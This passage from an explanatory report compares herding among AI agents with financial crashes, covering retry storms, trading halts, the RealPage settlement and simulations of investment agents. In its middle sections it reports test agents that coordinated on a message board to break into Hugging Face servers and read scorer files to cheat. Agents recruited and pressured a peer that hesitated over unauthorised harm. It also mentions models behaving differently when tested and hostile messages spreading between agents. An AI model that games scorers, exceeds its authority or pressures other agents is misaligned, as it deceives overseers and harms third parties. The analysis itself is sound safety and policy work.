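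Mori and Johnson also gave all the agents in a group the same personality. With three agents and one place, cautious agents caused an overload in 25% of rounds, close to the 26% expected if each agent went at random one time in three. The overload rate was 70% for contrarians, 81% for agents told that patterns repeat, and 89% for optimists.

Mori and Johnson say that the agents that followed patterns were herding, but their measurements give little support for this. By their measure of diversity, those three agents were equivalent to 2.95 independent ones, so their choices hardly moved together. The researchers caution that this measure reveals little about agents that ask nearly every time. Still, three unrelated agents that each asked 72% of the time would produce the same 81%. The likelier explanation is that each agent consistently asked too often. Having each agent toss its own coin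 fixes bad timing, but agents that all ask too often also have to ask less.

Asking less can also cause problems. About a quarter of the 154 agents in the experiments rarely asked for a place, and their longest wait for one averaged 73.5 rounds. A device in a building or power grid that got nothing for that long would in effect have failed, but no overload alarm would go off.

Agents may share limited space better when they can talk to each other. *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025) let LLM agents communicate and move around near a simulated bar. As Mori and Johnson summarise it, the 20 agents formed social groups, and attendance settled slightly above capacity. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show that talking caused the different results. Both are also far too small to predict what 100 or 10,000 agents would do.

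### Trying again at the same moment

Computer engineers have long known a form of crowding, called a retry storm, that requires no judgement. When a service fails, the programs that use it usually try again. If their requests all fail together, they may all retry together, and the surge can stop the service from recovering.

Suppose a service can do 1,000 units of work a second. Serving a request takes one unit, and rejecting one takes a tenth of a unit. Normally 800 new requests arrive each second, and clients retry any failed request a second later.

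After a break of two seconds, the service faces 1,600 old requests and 800 new ones. It can serve 844 of them in the next second, slightly more than the 800 that arrive, so it starts to catch up. After a ten-second break, it faces 8,800 requests and uses most of its capacity to reject them. It serves 133 in the next second, 59 in the one after, and then none. The original fault is gone, but the service will not recover until its users stop sending requests.

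Amazon's published summary of an outage on 20 September 2015 describes such a storm inside DynamoDB, a database service that many websites use. After a brief network fault, many storage servers queried an internal directory at the same time to find out which data they were responsible for. The directory could not respond to them all within the time limit. Servers that got no response stopped accepting customers' requests and retried, which kept the directory busy. It was too busy even to accept commands to add capacity, so engineers had to pause the servers' requests before they could enlarge it.

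The same outage is an example of simultaneous withdrawal, because customers lost many servers at once. Each server had a sensible reason to stop, since it could not confirm which data it held. Some market makers stopped in 2010 for a similar reason, as they could not trust the prices on their screens.

LLM agents could withdraw in the same way if each passes difficult cases to a person. Suppose 1,000 agents each handle ten requests an hour and pass 1% of them to staff, who receive 100 requests an hour and can handle 120. If an unusual notice makes every agent pass on 10%, the staff receive 1,000 an hour. This example is invented, and neither METR nor OpenAI describes anything like it.

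Late on 4 July, before the attack on Hugging Face, agents used OpenAI's internal software store so heavily that it became unavailable, according to OpenAI. The company does not say that repeated requests caused the outage, so it is evidence of crowding but not of a retry storm. An LLM agent can read an error message and decide to wait, which an ordinary program does only if its programmer planned for it. But an agent that persists with its task may try other routes or start helper agents, which adds more requests. OpenAI says that the agents in its tests rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible.

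### Deadlines in place of debts

For AI agents to repeat the spiral of 2007, one agent's exit would have to push the others closer to a limit that makes them exit too. Deadlines might work this way. If a service slows down, agents run out of time, abandon half-finished jobs and start again, and the wasted work slows the service further. This is plausible, but neither METR nor OpenAI reports it.

Budgets did affect the agents in July, but in a different way. Agents that organised the work looked for others with little budget left and asked them to run experiments that could ruin those agents' own tasks. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's analysis ranked as leading coordinators of the attack. METR doesn't know why, but thinks an outside process ended them. Nothing suggests that one agent's exit led to another's,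 the way one forced sale probably led to another in 2007.

### When agents take each other's activity as news

The selling program of 2010 counted resale as demand, and agents on the message board made similar mistakes. Some set alerts to go off when the test's scorer opened a certain file. Several alerts went off because the agents had opened the file themselves, and they had to tell the others that it was a false alarm. Another agent predicted a wave of computer restarts from the gap between two earlier waves and persuaded others to bring their plans forward, but no restarts came at the predicted time.

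The crowd also attracted newcomers. One agent that found the board wrote, "Wow huge distributed agent swarm...Maybe we should join", and named a group to work with. METR found that agents often joined a line of work without much thought about whether it would help with their own task. The same could happen in everyday work, such as when a coding agent picks the software with the most downloads. If other coding agents made most of those downloads, the count is weaker evidence of the software's quality than it seems.

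This appears to contradict the trading experiment by Hansen and Lee, in which models hardly ever followed other traders, but either of two differences could explain the contrast. The models in the experiment had to infer what other traders knew from what those traders bought, while agents on the board could read what others had found and wanted done. The research model was also newer, and OpenAI believes that its habit of contacting other agents grew out of training in which some agents were allowed to work together.

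### Did the agents react alike, or recruit each other?

Both happened. Shared conditions gave the agents a motive, while messages gave them the means and determined when they joined.

METR had AI analysts classify why 100 agents joined the attack in its busiest hour, and an agent could have several reasons. Of the 100, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 were acting on an assignment from another agent, and 21 wanted to help their peers. METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail, but the gap between the first two figures and the last two is large. Most of these agents wanted something from Hugging Face for much the same reason, as one would expect of copies stuck on similar tasks.

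A shared motive doesn't explain when the agents joined the attack. They had been stuck for days, yet only about 20% of those on the board had taken part before the morning of 11 July. Then one agent discovered how to read files on a Hugging Face server, another repeated the method and posted it, and participation rose above 90% within hours. Agents would probably have looked for ways to cheat even without the board, since many were doing so before they found it, but each would have had to discover the passwords and weak points for itself.

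Most of this was not herding in the strict sense, because the agents received a discovery they could test, whereas a shopkeeper in a cascade sees only what others chose. Still, some agents did set aside their own judgement about whether they should take part. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, though METR found one that called it malicious and stayed out. OpenAI describes another that paused after recognising that it should not do unauthorised harm. A second agent then wrote "GO" on the board and gave the paused agent six minutes.

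Some agents accepted experiments that could ruin their own tasks because the results would help others, whereas no fund in August 2007 sold at a loss to help its competitors.

A better test would run the same tasks without a message board, and again with a board but agents running on several models. Neither METR nor OpenAI reports such a comparison, so the size of each effect is unknown.

Nagaraj and Lee describe in theory how agents multiply harm by deferring to each other. In a simple version, 10 agents in a large fleet act unprompted, and each agent that acts prompts 0.5 more to act on average. The first 10 prompt 5, who prompt 2.5, and the total approaches 20. If each agent prompts 0.8 more, the total approaches 50. Nagaraj and Lee add that if agents defer to each other more under stress, they begin to move together even without a common shock.

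A hostile message can spread in the same way. If ten agents read a channel and a compromised agent's message has more than a 10% chance of taking over each reader, each compromised agent takes over more than one other on average. Wang and Saxena estimate from published attack rates that ten readers are enough for an outbreak, even if the agents run the leading model that best resisted such attacks in one benchmark.

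### Where fleets and markets differ

A share's price links everyone who holds it, but most other work has no such link. If 1,000 coding agents make the same mistake in the programs of 1,000 companies, people have 1,000 faults to repair, but one fault doesn't make the next one worse unless the agents also share a service, a message channel or code that other programs rely on. Electricity is an exception. According to *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), LLM agents are beginning to manage generators, batteries and large buildings in electricity markets, where the amount that each supplies affects the price for all.

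Few agents outside finance use leverage, so a small loss seldom forces them to do anything. A slow service may delay an agent's owner, but no lender demands that the agent stop.

Markets also reward people who trade against the crowd, such as those who bought what the quantitative funds were dumping in August 2007, and their buying helps to end a crash. Nobody earns money by avoiding an overloaded server unless its owner charges less at quiet times, so a fleet of AI agents may lack this correction and be worse off than a market.

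Other differences make herding a greater risk among AI agents than in the market cases. The funds of 2007 held similar shares, but each had its own rules and debts. Copies of one model can be identical, so a message that misleads one is likely to mislead many. They may also understand each other unusually well. METR noticed that agents on the board immediately understood notes that seemed too short to make sense, and suggests that copies of a model working on similar tasks already share the missing context.

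Agents that run computer systems can also do many more things than a trading program, which can only buy, sell or wait. An exchange can watch the price and act when it moves too far. OpenAI's agents went from a software store to the open internet, then to a computer rented by another company's customer, and from there to Hugging Face. No single number would have tracked all of this. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security alert on 27 June led staff to agents that were using the software store as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

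Some actions by AI agents are permanent. Exchanges could cancel the most extreme trades of the flash crash, but nobody can undo a leak of private data or restore deleted records that had no backup. Nagaraj and Lee argue that only prevention works against such harm. They also argue that agents have no equivalent of bank capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses such as bad loans. A reserve of money wouldn't make leaked data private again. However, their proof that only prevention works assumes that nobody can review and stop an action before it happens. That assumption is too strong for purchases or code changes that an owner can hold until a person approves them.

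## Which safeguards have worked in markets, and would they work for AI agents?

Trading halts have a fairly good record against fast crashes, but they depend on exchanges, and most AI agents outside finance don't operate through anything similar. Limits on shared data can stop a vendor from using one customer's secrets to advise another, but not from giving all its customers the same advice. Making programs act at different times takes little effort and has worked well in computer networks. A simulation from October 2026 suggests that it would also help with investment agents, and that buying models from more companies would hardly help.

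### How exchanges stop trading

American exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987. They now stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, stop it again at 13%, and end it for the day at 20%. The flash crash of May 2010 did not trigger them, because the first threshold was then a 10% fall in the Dow and the index fell slightly less than that.

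After the flash crash, regulators added price bands for individual stocks. Exchanges now refuse to trade a stock too far from its average price over the previous five minutes. The limit is 5% for most large companies, though it used to be 10% in the first minutes of the day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. These bands would have prevented the trades at one cent in 2010.

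A halt interrupts a feedback loop because the price stops changing, so programs have nothing new to react to. During the halt, staff can check their data, and investors who need minutes to decide can enter buy orders. Trading usually restarts with an auction, which collects buy and sell orders and matches them at one price. The five-second pause in the E-mini worked this way, and the price steadied soon afterwards.

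Halts don't help with some kinds of herding. In August 2007 the share index rose on two of the days when quantitative funds lost money, and their daily losses of 1% to 3% would have been too small to trigger a price band. A 15-minute halt also doesn't reduce what a fund owes. Nor would halts work for rents that rise gradually over ten years, because there is no sudden move to interrupt and no exchange to interrupt it.

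### The record since 2010

On 24 August 2015, after Chinese shares had plunged overnight, the American market opened in disorder. SEC staff later counted 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and funds that day, most of them in exchange-traded funds. An exchange-traded fund, such as SPY, holds a basket of shares, and arbitrageurs normally keep its price close to the value of that basket. That morning many shares had not opened or were paused, so arbitrageurs could neither value the baskets nor trade them, and many stopped trading. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 briefly fell by about a quarter, while the index was down only around 5%. Some of the pauses delayed the recovery, because a price that rises too fast also triggers one.

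The price bands had paused trading in each share separately, and the prices of related shares stopped moving together. The exchanges later changed their rules for reopening a share after a pause.

The market-wide breaker had its first real test in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. It stopped trading on four days.

| March 2020 | S&P 500 when trading stopped | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
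| Monday 9 | −7% | −7.6% |
| Thursday 12 | −7% | −9.5% |
| Monday 16 | −7% or more | −12.0% |
| Wednesday 18 | −7% | −5.2% |

Prices ended lower than at the halt on three of the four days, but investors had plenty of bad news, and a halt is meant to slow a fall rather than reverse it. The index never reached the 13% threshold. A working group set up by the exchanges concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed trading without doing harm. However, the exchanges were judging their own rule, and nobody can know how those days would have gone without it.

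The main objection to circuit breakers is that traders rush to sell before a halt locks them in. Suppose an investor must raise cash today and the market is down 6%. If she waits, the fall may reach 7% and trigger a halt that leaves her unable to sell, so she sells now, and so does everyone else in her position. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam described this "magnet effect" in a 1994 theoretical paper.

The best-known example is the circuit breaker China introduced in January 2016, which stopped trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5% and for the rest of the day after 7%. The market hit both thresholds on 4 January, the first day under the rule, and again on 7 January, when it closed within half an hour of opening. The second halt came within minutes of trading resuming. The regulator suspended the rule on the evening of 7 January. Because the two thresholds were so close together, anyone still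 holding shares after a 5% fall had good reason to sell quickly. The US thresholds of 7% and 13% are further apart.

### Where could anyone stop AI agents?

A trading halt works because share orders must pass through a limited number of venues, which all stop on the same signal. In 2010 the five-second pause covered only E-mini futures, and shares kept falling on other venues. AI agents that write code or buy goods have no common venue, but several companies could each stop some of the agents' activity.

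| Possible gateway | What it could stop | What would get past it |
|---|---|---|
| A company that hosts a model | Every agent that runs on its models | Agents on other models, including those that owners run on their own machines |
| A bank or payment network | Purchases and transfers | Changes to code, leaks of data |
| A software store or code-hosting site | Downloads and releases of code | Most other actions |
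| The owner's own control program | Everything that one fleet does | Other owners' fleets |

The model's host is the closest thing agents have to an exchange, because an agent has to call the model before each step. The host would need a signal other than price to trigger a halt. It could count how many agents are about to install the same package or delete a database, and pause those actions when the count reaches ten times its usual level. But all coding agents should install a genuine security fix on the night it comes out, and pausing those installs would leave their owners exposed.

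Stopping an agent can also do damage. When an exchange halts trading, traders keep their shares, but an agent stopped halfway through moving a database may leave half of it in each place. A halt should therefore wait until the agent can stop safely. If thousands of agents stop at once, the people and programs that rely on them lose them all together, and the same kind of simultaneous withdrawal made the flash crash worse. Restarting them all in the same second could cause a retry storm.

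### Breeden's circuit breakers and kill switches

Unlike a circuit breaker, a kill switch usually shuts down one program or one firm, with no set time for restarting. Trading firms have learned to want one. In August 2012 Knight Capital, an American broker, installed new software on seven of its eight servers, and the old code on the eighth began sending orders without end. Knight lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes, according to the SEC's order against the firm. A kill switch is of limited use to people who don't know which program is at fault, and at one point Knight's staff removed the new software from the seven working servers, which then began to fail in the same way.

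Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor, raised both ideas for AI in a June 2026 speech in Sintra. *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*, in The Business Times, reported her fear that agents responding alike to the same prompts could make prices swing harder when markets are already under stress. The Bank is considering whether markets need circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Breeden did not announce a rule, a threshold or a body to trigger them. *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) reported that by the end of September the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, was calling for a kill switch for AI before regulation.

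Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* quotes Breeden as saying that the usual alternative, a human in the loop for every action, "is unlikely to be realistic". Her own proposal is practical for financial markets, because AI agents' orders go through the same exchanges as everyone else's, and existing circuit breakers would stop them too. Stopping only the AI agents would be new. Exchanges would need to know which orders come from AI agents, and a firm that feared being stopped might prefer not to label them.

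A switch also works only if someone is willing to use it. OpenAI's staff had a warning about its agents' message board nearly two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began, but let the test continue. This is an argument for automatic triggers, even though they cause false alarms.

### What RealPage may no longer do

RealPage's settlement with the government is the most detailed attempt so far to limit what a shared vendor may do with its customers' data. *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reported on 19 May 2026 that a federal judge had approved it, and a Justice Department filing from that July describes the judgment as entered. The Justice Department proposed these main terms in November 2025:

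| Subject | What RealPage must stop | What it may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending a rent | Using other owners' private data | Using public data, and what a landlord has entered about competitors |
| Training its models | Using other owners' private data that are under 12 months old or come from current leases | Using older data from leases that have ended |
| Geography | Learning how renters differ between places within a state | Learning statewide differences, in three models that predict applications and renewals |
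| Features | Limits that hold back rent cuts more than increases, and obstacles to rejecting a recommendation | Automatic acceptance, within limits that the landlord has set |
| Meetings | Discussions of pricing strategy, or of market trends drawn from private data | Discussions of how the software works |

The age limit makes the data less useful as a signal between competitors. A lease that ended last year shows something about how renters behave, but very little about how many apartments the building next door will have empty next month. The geographic limit has a similar purpose. Landlords in Seattle compete with each other, and they can't learn what their rivals are doing from a model that only distinguishes between states.

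One term requires variety in the artificial curves that RealPage can use to estimate how demand responds to rent when it has too little data about a building. It may not use the same curve for different owners' buildings in one metropolitan area. For a new building, it may also use another owner's private data, but only from outside the area, only when the building's own owner has nothing comparable, and only until the building has two years of its own data.

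A monitor will check all this for three years, and for up to 18 months more if the government wants it. The government chooses the monitor, subject to the court's approval, and RealPage pays. The monitor may inspect the code, interview staff and examine how RealPage trains its models. The reports go to the government, which normally isn't allowed to publish them, so tenants and researchers will probably not learn what the monitor finds. If the government decides within five years that the judgment has not repaired the harm, it can ask the court for further remedies.

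### Does the settlement change much?

The government received eight public comments on the RealPage settlement and stood by it, according to the Justice Department's *United States et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2026). Perlman (2026), in *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*, describes how the government defended the deal against a group that wanted stricter enforcement.

The strongest objection to the settlement is that RealPage may still use one program to recommend rents to competing landlords, drawing on public data and what each landlord enters about its competitors. If Calder-Wang and Kim are right about LRO, which worked mainly from such data, landlords could comply with every limit on private data and still price jointly. The terms on the program's features should help a little, because a program that cuts rents as readily as it raises them gives competitors less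 protection. Nobody has yet published a comparison of rents before and after the changes.

The judgment also binds only RealPage and imposes no fine, but the company and its customers have faced pressure from other cases. WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active* reports that North Carolina is pursuing its own case. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that several states have told the court that the federal deal doesn't end their claims. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reports that a court in Tennessee has approved settlements of nearly $360 million in tenants' lawsuits. If Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate of $105 million a month is right, that equals about three and a half months of added rent.

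The rule on private data would carry over best to AI agents. A company that sells purchasing agents to two competing supermarkets could keep each one's plans out of the other's prompts and out of the model's training data, and a monitor could check the records. Inspecting the code would reveal less than it does with RealPage, since an LLM's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers that nobody can read like a formula, so the monitor would have to test what the agents do. None of these terms would have affected the GPT-4 agents that kept prices high in Fish and colleagues' experiment, because they saw only prices that any competitor could see.

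### New York, California and the trouble with broad bans

New York went further than the settlement. Morgan Lewis' *New York Bans Algorithmic Rent-Setting Tools, Signaling Heightened State Antitrust Enforcement* (2025) describes the state's law as the first state ban on algorithmic pricing tools for residential rents. It took effect on 15 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY Algorithmic Rent Pricing Ban Goes Into Effect Under New Law* (2025), and RealPage sued. The law bars landlords from setting rents on the advice of software that performs a "coordinating function". It also bars companies from helping landlords agree not to compete, for example by licensing such software to them.

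On 29 September 2026 a federal judge stopped New York's attorney general from enforcing the part of the state's algorithmic rent-pricing law aimed at landlords. The judge objected that it did not distinguish between public and private data, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York’s Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law* (2026). On her reading, a landlord could break the law by hiring a consultant who looked up advertised rents and put them through a program. She treated the software's recommendations as commercial speech, which the American constitution protects to a degree, and called the decision a "close call", according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up A First Amendment Test* (2026).

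The ban on vendors remains in force, and private plaintiffs can still sue landlords. The attorney general asked the judge to reconsider, and RealPage opposed the request (Monterose 2026, *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*, 28 October). New Jersey has passed a differently worded law that takes effect in July 2027.

California's law AB 325 has been in force since 1 January 2026 and covers every industry. It defines a common pricing algorithm as a method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data to recommend or influence a price. Companies may not use or distribute one as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coerce anyone into adopting its prices. Competitors may therefore still use the same software if there is no agreement or coercion. Two shops whose agents run on the same LLM and read each other's websites might meet the definition, but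 a plaintiff would still have to prove an agreement.

The New York ruling suggests that shared AI models are hard to regulate, because a law limited to private data doesn't cover shared rules, and a law against shared rules may also cover ordinary advice.

### Waiting a random time

Programs can also be made to act at different times, which requires no law or agreement about data. In the earlier example of a retry storm, a service that could do 1,000 units of work a second never recovered from a ten-second break. If each client waits a random time of up to a minute before retrying, about 133 of the 8,000 old requests arrive each second along with 800 new ones, and the service can handle them all.

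Engineers have used random delays since the early computer networks of the 1970s, usually with a rule that doubles the wait after each failure. In 2015, Marc Brooker of Amazon simulated 100 programs competing to update the same record. Adding random delays to the doubling rule cut the number of calls by more than half.

Random delays should work equally well for LLM agents, because it doesn't matter how alike the agents are as long as they wait different lengths of time. The delay should come from an ordinary random number generator in the program that runs the agent, because an LLM asked for a random number tends to pick from the same few, so many copies would return at the same time. Random delays don't help if the agents' total demand is more than the service can ever provide.

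Vendors can stagger updates in the same way, by giving a new version to 1% of users first. After the crash of July 2024, CrowdStrike promised to release its updates in stages. Staged releases protect users from faults that show up quickly, but probably not from a slight loss of skill in a coding agent.

### Kohli's simulation of investment agents

Traders are less willing to wait, since the price may move against them. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) is the most detailed test of whether variety would help there. It simulates AI agents that manage the savings of many small investors. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, Saurabh Kohli, and has not been peer reviewed, so its numbers are best read as the results of its assumptions.

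The simulated market has 20 shares, with price histories built from real daily returns of large American companies between 1990 and 2022. AI agents manage 5% of the market's value. Each has a client with a fixed target, such as 60% in shares, and follows the same steps.

The agent forms an opinion about each share. Part of the opinion is common to all models, part is specific to the company that made the agent's model, and part comes from the client's own circumstances. It also expects recent price trends to continue. The agent uses its opinion to adjust the portfolio slightly, but only when the client talks to it, which clients do more often after big market moves.

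Each agent then applies automatic risk rules every day. Half of the agents reduce their clients' shareholdings when prices become more volatile. Three in ten sell half of the client's shares once the portfolio has fallen 15% from its peak. The agents carry out these sales at once, which pushes prices down and raises volatility and losses for everybody else.

Kohli calculates how many independent investors the agents' opinions are worth. Let p be the share of an opinion's variance that comes from the client, c the share of the rest that is common to all models, and H the probability that two randomly chosen clients use the same model company. Then

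mean correlation = (1 − p) × (c + (1 − c) × H)

and for a large number of clients the effective number is 1 divided by this. Kohli takes H = 0.66 from chatbot usage in September 2026, when one company had 80.5% of it, and c = 0.48 from the work of Ross and colleagues. With p = 0.4, the correlation is 0.49 and the effective number about 2.0. If no two clients shared a model company, it would rise only to 3.5.

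Kohli measures danger by how far the agents' own trades push down the share index over five days, in the worst 1% of cases. The fall was 1.4% when agents managed 5% of the market and 2.2% when they managed 15%. He then tested changes to the agents while keeping the clients, opinions and underlying returns the same.

| Change | Effect on the worst falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model companies | +0.2% (± 5) |
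| More weight on the client's circumstances (p = 0.8) | +6% (± 3) |
| Random noise in agents' opinions | 0% to +12% |
| Sales spread over five days | −24% (± 6) |
| Different settings for the risk rules | −52% (± 6) |
| A cap on agents' trading once it exceeds 20% of daily volume | −35% (± 4) |
| Spread sales, different settings and the cap together | −63% (± 4) |

Varying the settings alone thus produces most of the effect, but reaching the full 63% also requires slower sales and a kind of circuit breaker for AI agents. When the three were combined, the cap applied on only 0.7% of days.

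The more effective remedy depended on why the agents sold. When all of them sold because of volatility, varying their settings cut the worst falls by 65%, and spreading out sales cut them by 19%. When all of them sold because of losses, spreading out sales cut the worst falls by 34%, while varying the settings made no clear difference (−8%, ± 12). The second case resembles the earlier example of ten market makers with different loss limits, who left one after another until nobody was buying.

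### What drives the result

In Kohli's simulation, mixing models from different companies had no effect on market-wide falls, largely because the models mostly move money from one share to another. Fixed rules decide when to sell shares in general, and those rules are the same whichever model an agent uses. The choice of model could matter much more if an LLM itself decided when to leave the market, as happened when Wang and Saxena's fake headline made models sell everything. Kohli's agents are simple formulas, so the simulation can't show how often a real LLM would leave the market.

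The gain from varied settings is large because all agents with a given rule begin with the same formula and thresholds. Firms that already use different settings would gain less.

The figure of 2.0 depends heavily on p, which the paper does not measure. Over the range of p that Kohli explores elsewhere, the effective number rises from 1.5 at p = 0.2 to about 12 at p = 0.9. Shares of chatbot usage are also only a rough guide to who will manage people's money.

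No traders in the model look for bargains after a forced sale or sell early because they expect a forced sale. Kohli reran the combined measures under 14 other assumptions, including stronger and weaker effects of trades on prices, and the cut stayed between 59% and 70%. None of the 14 let the LLM decide when to sell.

Having more model companies did help when one of them failed. Kohli made one company's models wrongly pessimistic for five days. The index fell by up to 1.05% when that company served 80% of clients and by 0.19% when it served 10%. When every model received false news, the index fell by about 1.2% regardless of the number of companies. An owner who fears a bad update from one company therefore has reason to use a second, but needs another safeguard against false news.

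### Who can see the crowd?

In 2007 no fund knew how many others held its portfolio. Large American investment managers must publish their holdings of listed shares each quarter, but they have 45 days to do so, and the reports leave out short positions. Since 2012 many hedge funds have also reported confidentially to regulators. These reports did not prevent the failure of Archegos, a private investment firm, in March 2021. Archegos had made huge bets on a few shares through contracts with several banks. Each bank saw only its own contracts, and together the banks lost more than $10 billion.

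Competitors can copy a disclosed position or sell ahead of a fund in trouble, so publishing more may not be the answer. A regulator could instead publish only totals. Kohli shows that a total is enough to estimate the effective number of independent agents. If every client's daily trade is scaled so that its typical size is 1, the effective number is the square of the number of clients divided by the average square of the total. The 1,000 correlated traders in the first section typically had a surplus of about 318 shares, so their effective number is 1,000² / 318², or about 10.

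Companies could add up their totals with an encryption method that reveals only the sum, and add random noise to protect individual clients. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting Kohli tried, the noise changed the estimate by only 0.2%. But it also made the trading cap apply on an additional 23% of all days, a problem that disappeared with a million clients.

Kohli also tested what a supervisor should watch. An index based on the agents' total trades, market volatility and the effect of trades on prices explained 56% of the variation in later falls across simulated markets. Concentration among the companies supplying the AI models explained none of it. All the markets were simulated with the same market model, so the comparison depends on that model's assumptions.

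For agents outside finance, a useful first step would be to record which models, tools and data feeds each fleet depends on. The record would have to include helper agents, because fleets with different main models may still rely on the same helpers.

### Testing many agents together

Tests of single programs can miss dangers like the 2010 flash crash, so the Bank of England has tried testing a whole system, using people rather than programs. In its system-wide exploratory scenario of 2023 and 2024, it asked about 50 banks, insurers and funds how they would each respond to a severe market shock. It then worked out the combined effect of their answers on markets, and asked again. The Bank found that some funds were counting on loans that banks did not intend to make, which no firm could have discovered on its own.

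The same approach suits AI agents, because copies are cheap to run and a researcher can change one thing at a time. Breeden said the Bank is running experiments with the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. Computer Weekly reports that they want to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. A good test would be to give a thousand agents the same false headline, then repeat it with different models, news and risk settings, and measure how many agents act within the same minute each time.

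Such tests need the prompts, tools and limits that owners use, which many owners will regard as secret. Breeden also pointed to evidence that some models behave differently when tested, according to The Business Times. A fleet may therefore look calmer in a simulated market than it would be in a real one.

### Who would pay?

Each owner has good reason to choose the best model, even if everyone else uses it. Suppose 100 firms can choose between two models, and the more popular one earns its user $10,000 more a year. Each firm that switches to it also makes a shared failure worse, which costs each of the 100 firms an expected $200 a year. The firm that switches gains $9,800 after that cost, but the other 99 lose a total of $19,800. All 100 may therefore switch and end up worse off. The funds of 2007 had the same problem with borrowing.

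Kohli finds that the combined measures had no measurable cost for clients, but all the agents in his simulation adopt them together. He does not report what happens when one company spreads its sales over five days while its competitors sell at once. That company's clients would probably get worse prices in a crash, and it might have to explain to them why it waited. Kohli also recognises that risk rules exist to protect clients, and that a regulator who wants the rules to vary must still leave each client protected.

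Circuit breakers avoid this problem because the exchange applies them to everyone, so no trader loses business by obeying. Random delays became common because a client loses very little by waiting a few seconds. Owners lose more by spreading sales or using a second-best model, so they are unlikely to do either unless a rule also binds their competitors.

Vendors could bear part of the cost. RealPage must pay for its own monitor, and a company whose model runs a large share of the agents in a market could have a similar duty. Such a company can observe more of the agents than any of its customers can, and it can stagger updates across customers. It also has a stronger reason to act than a small vendor, because more of the damage from a shared failure would fall on its own customers. But it would not bear the losses of people who never chose its model, like the tenants in the RealPage case,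 unless the law made it liable to them.
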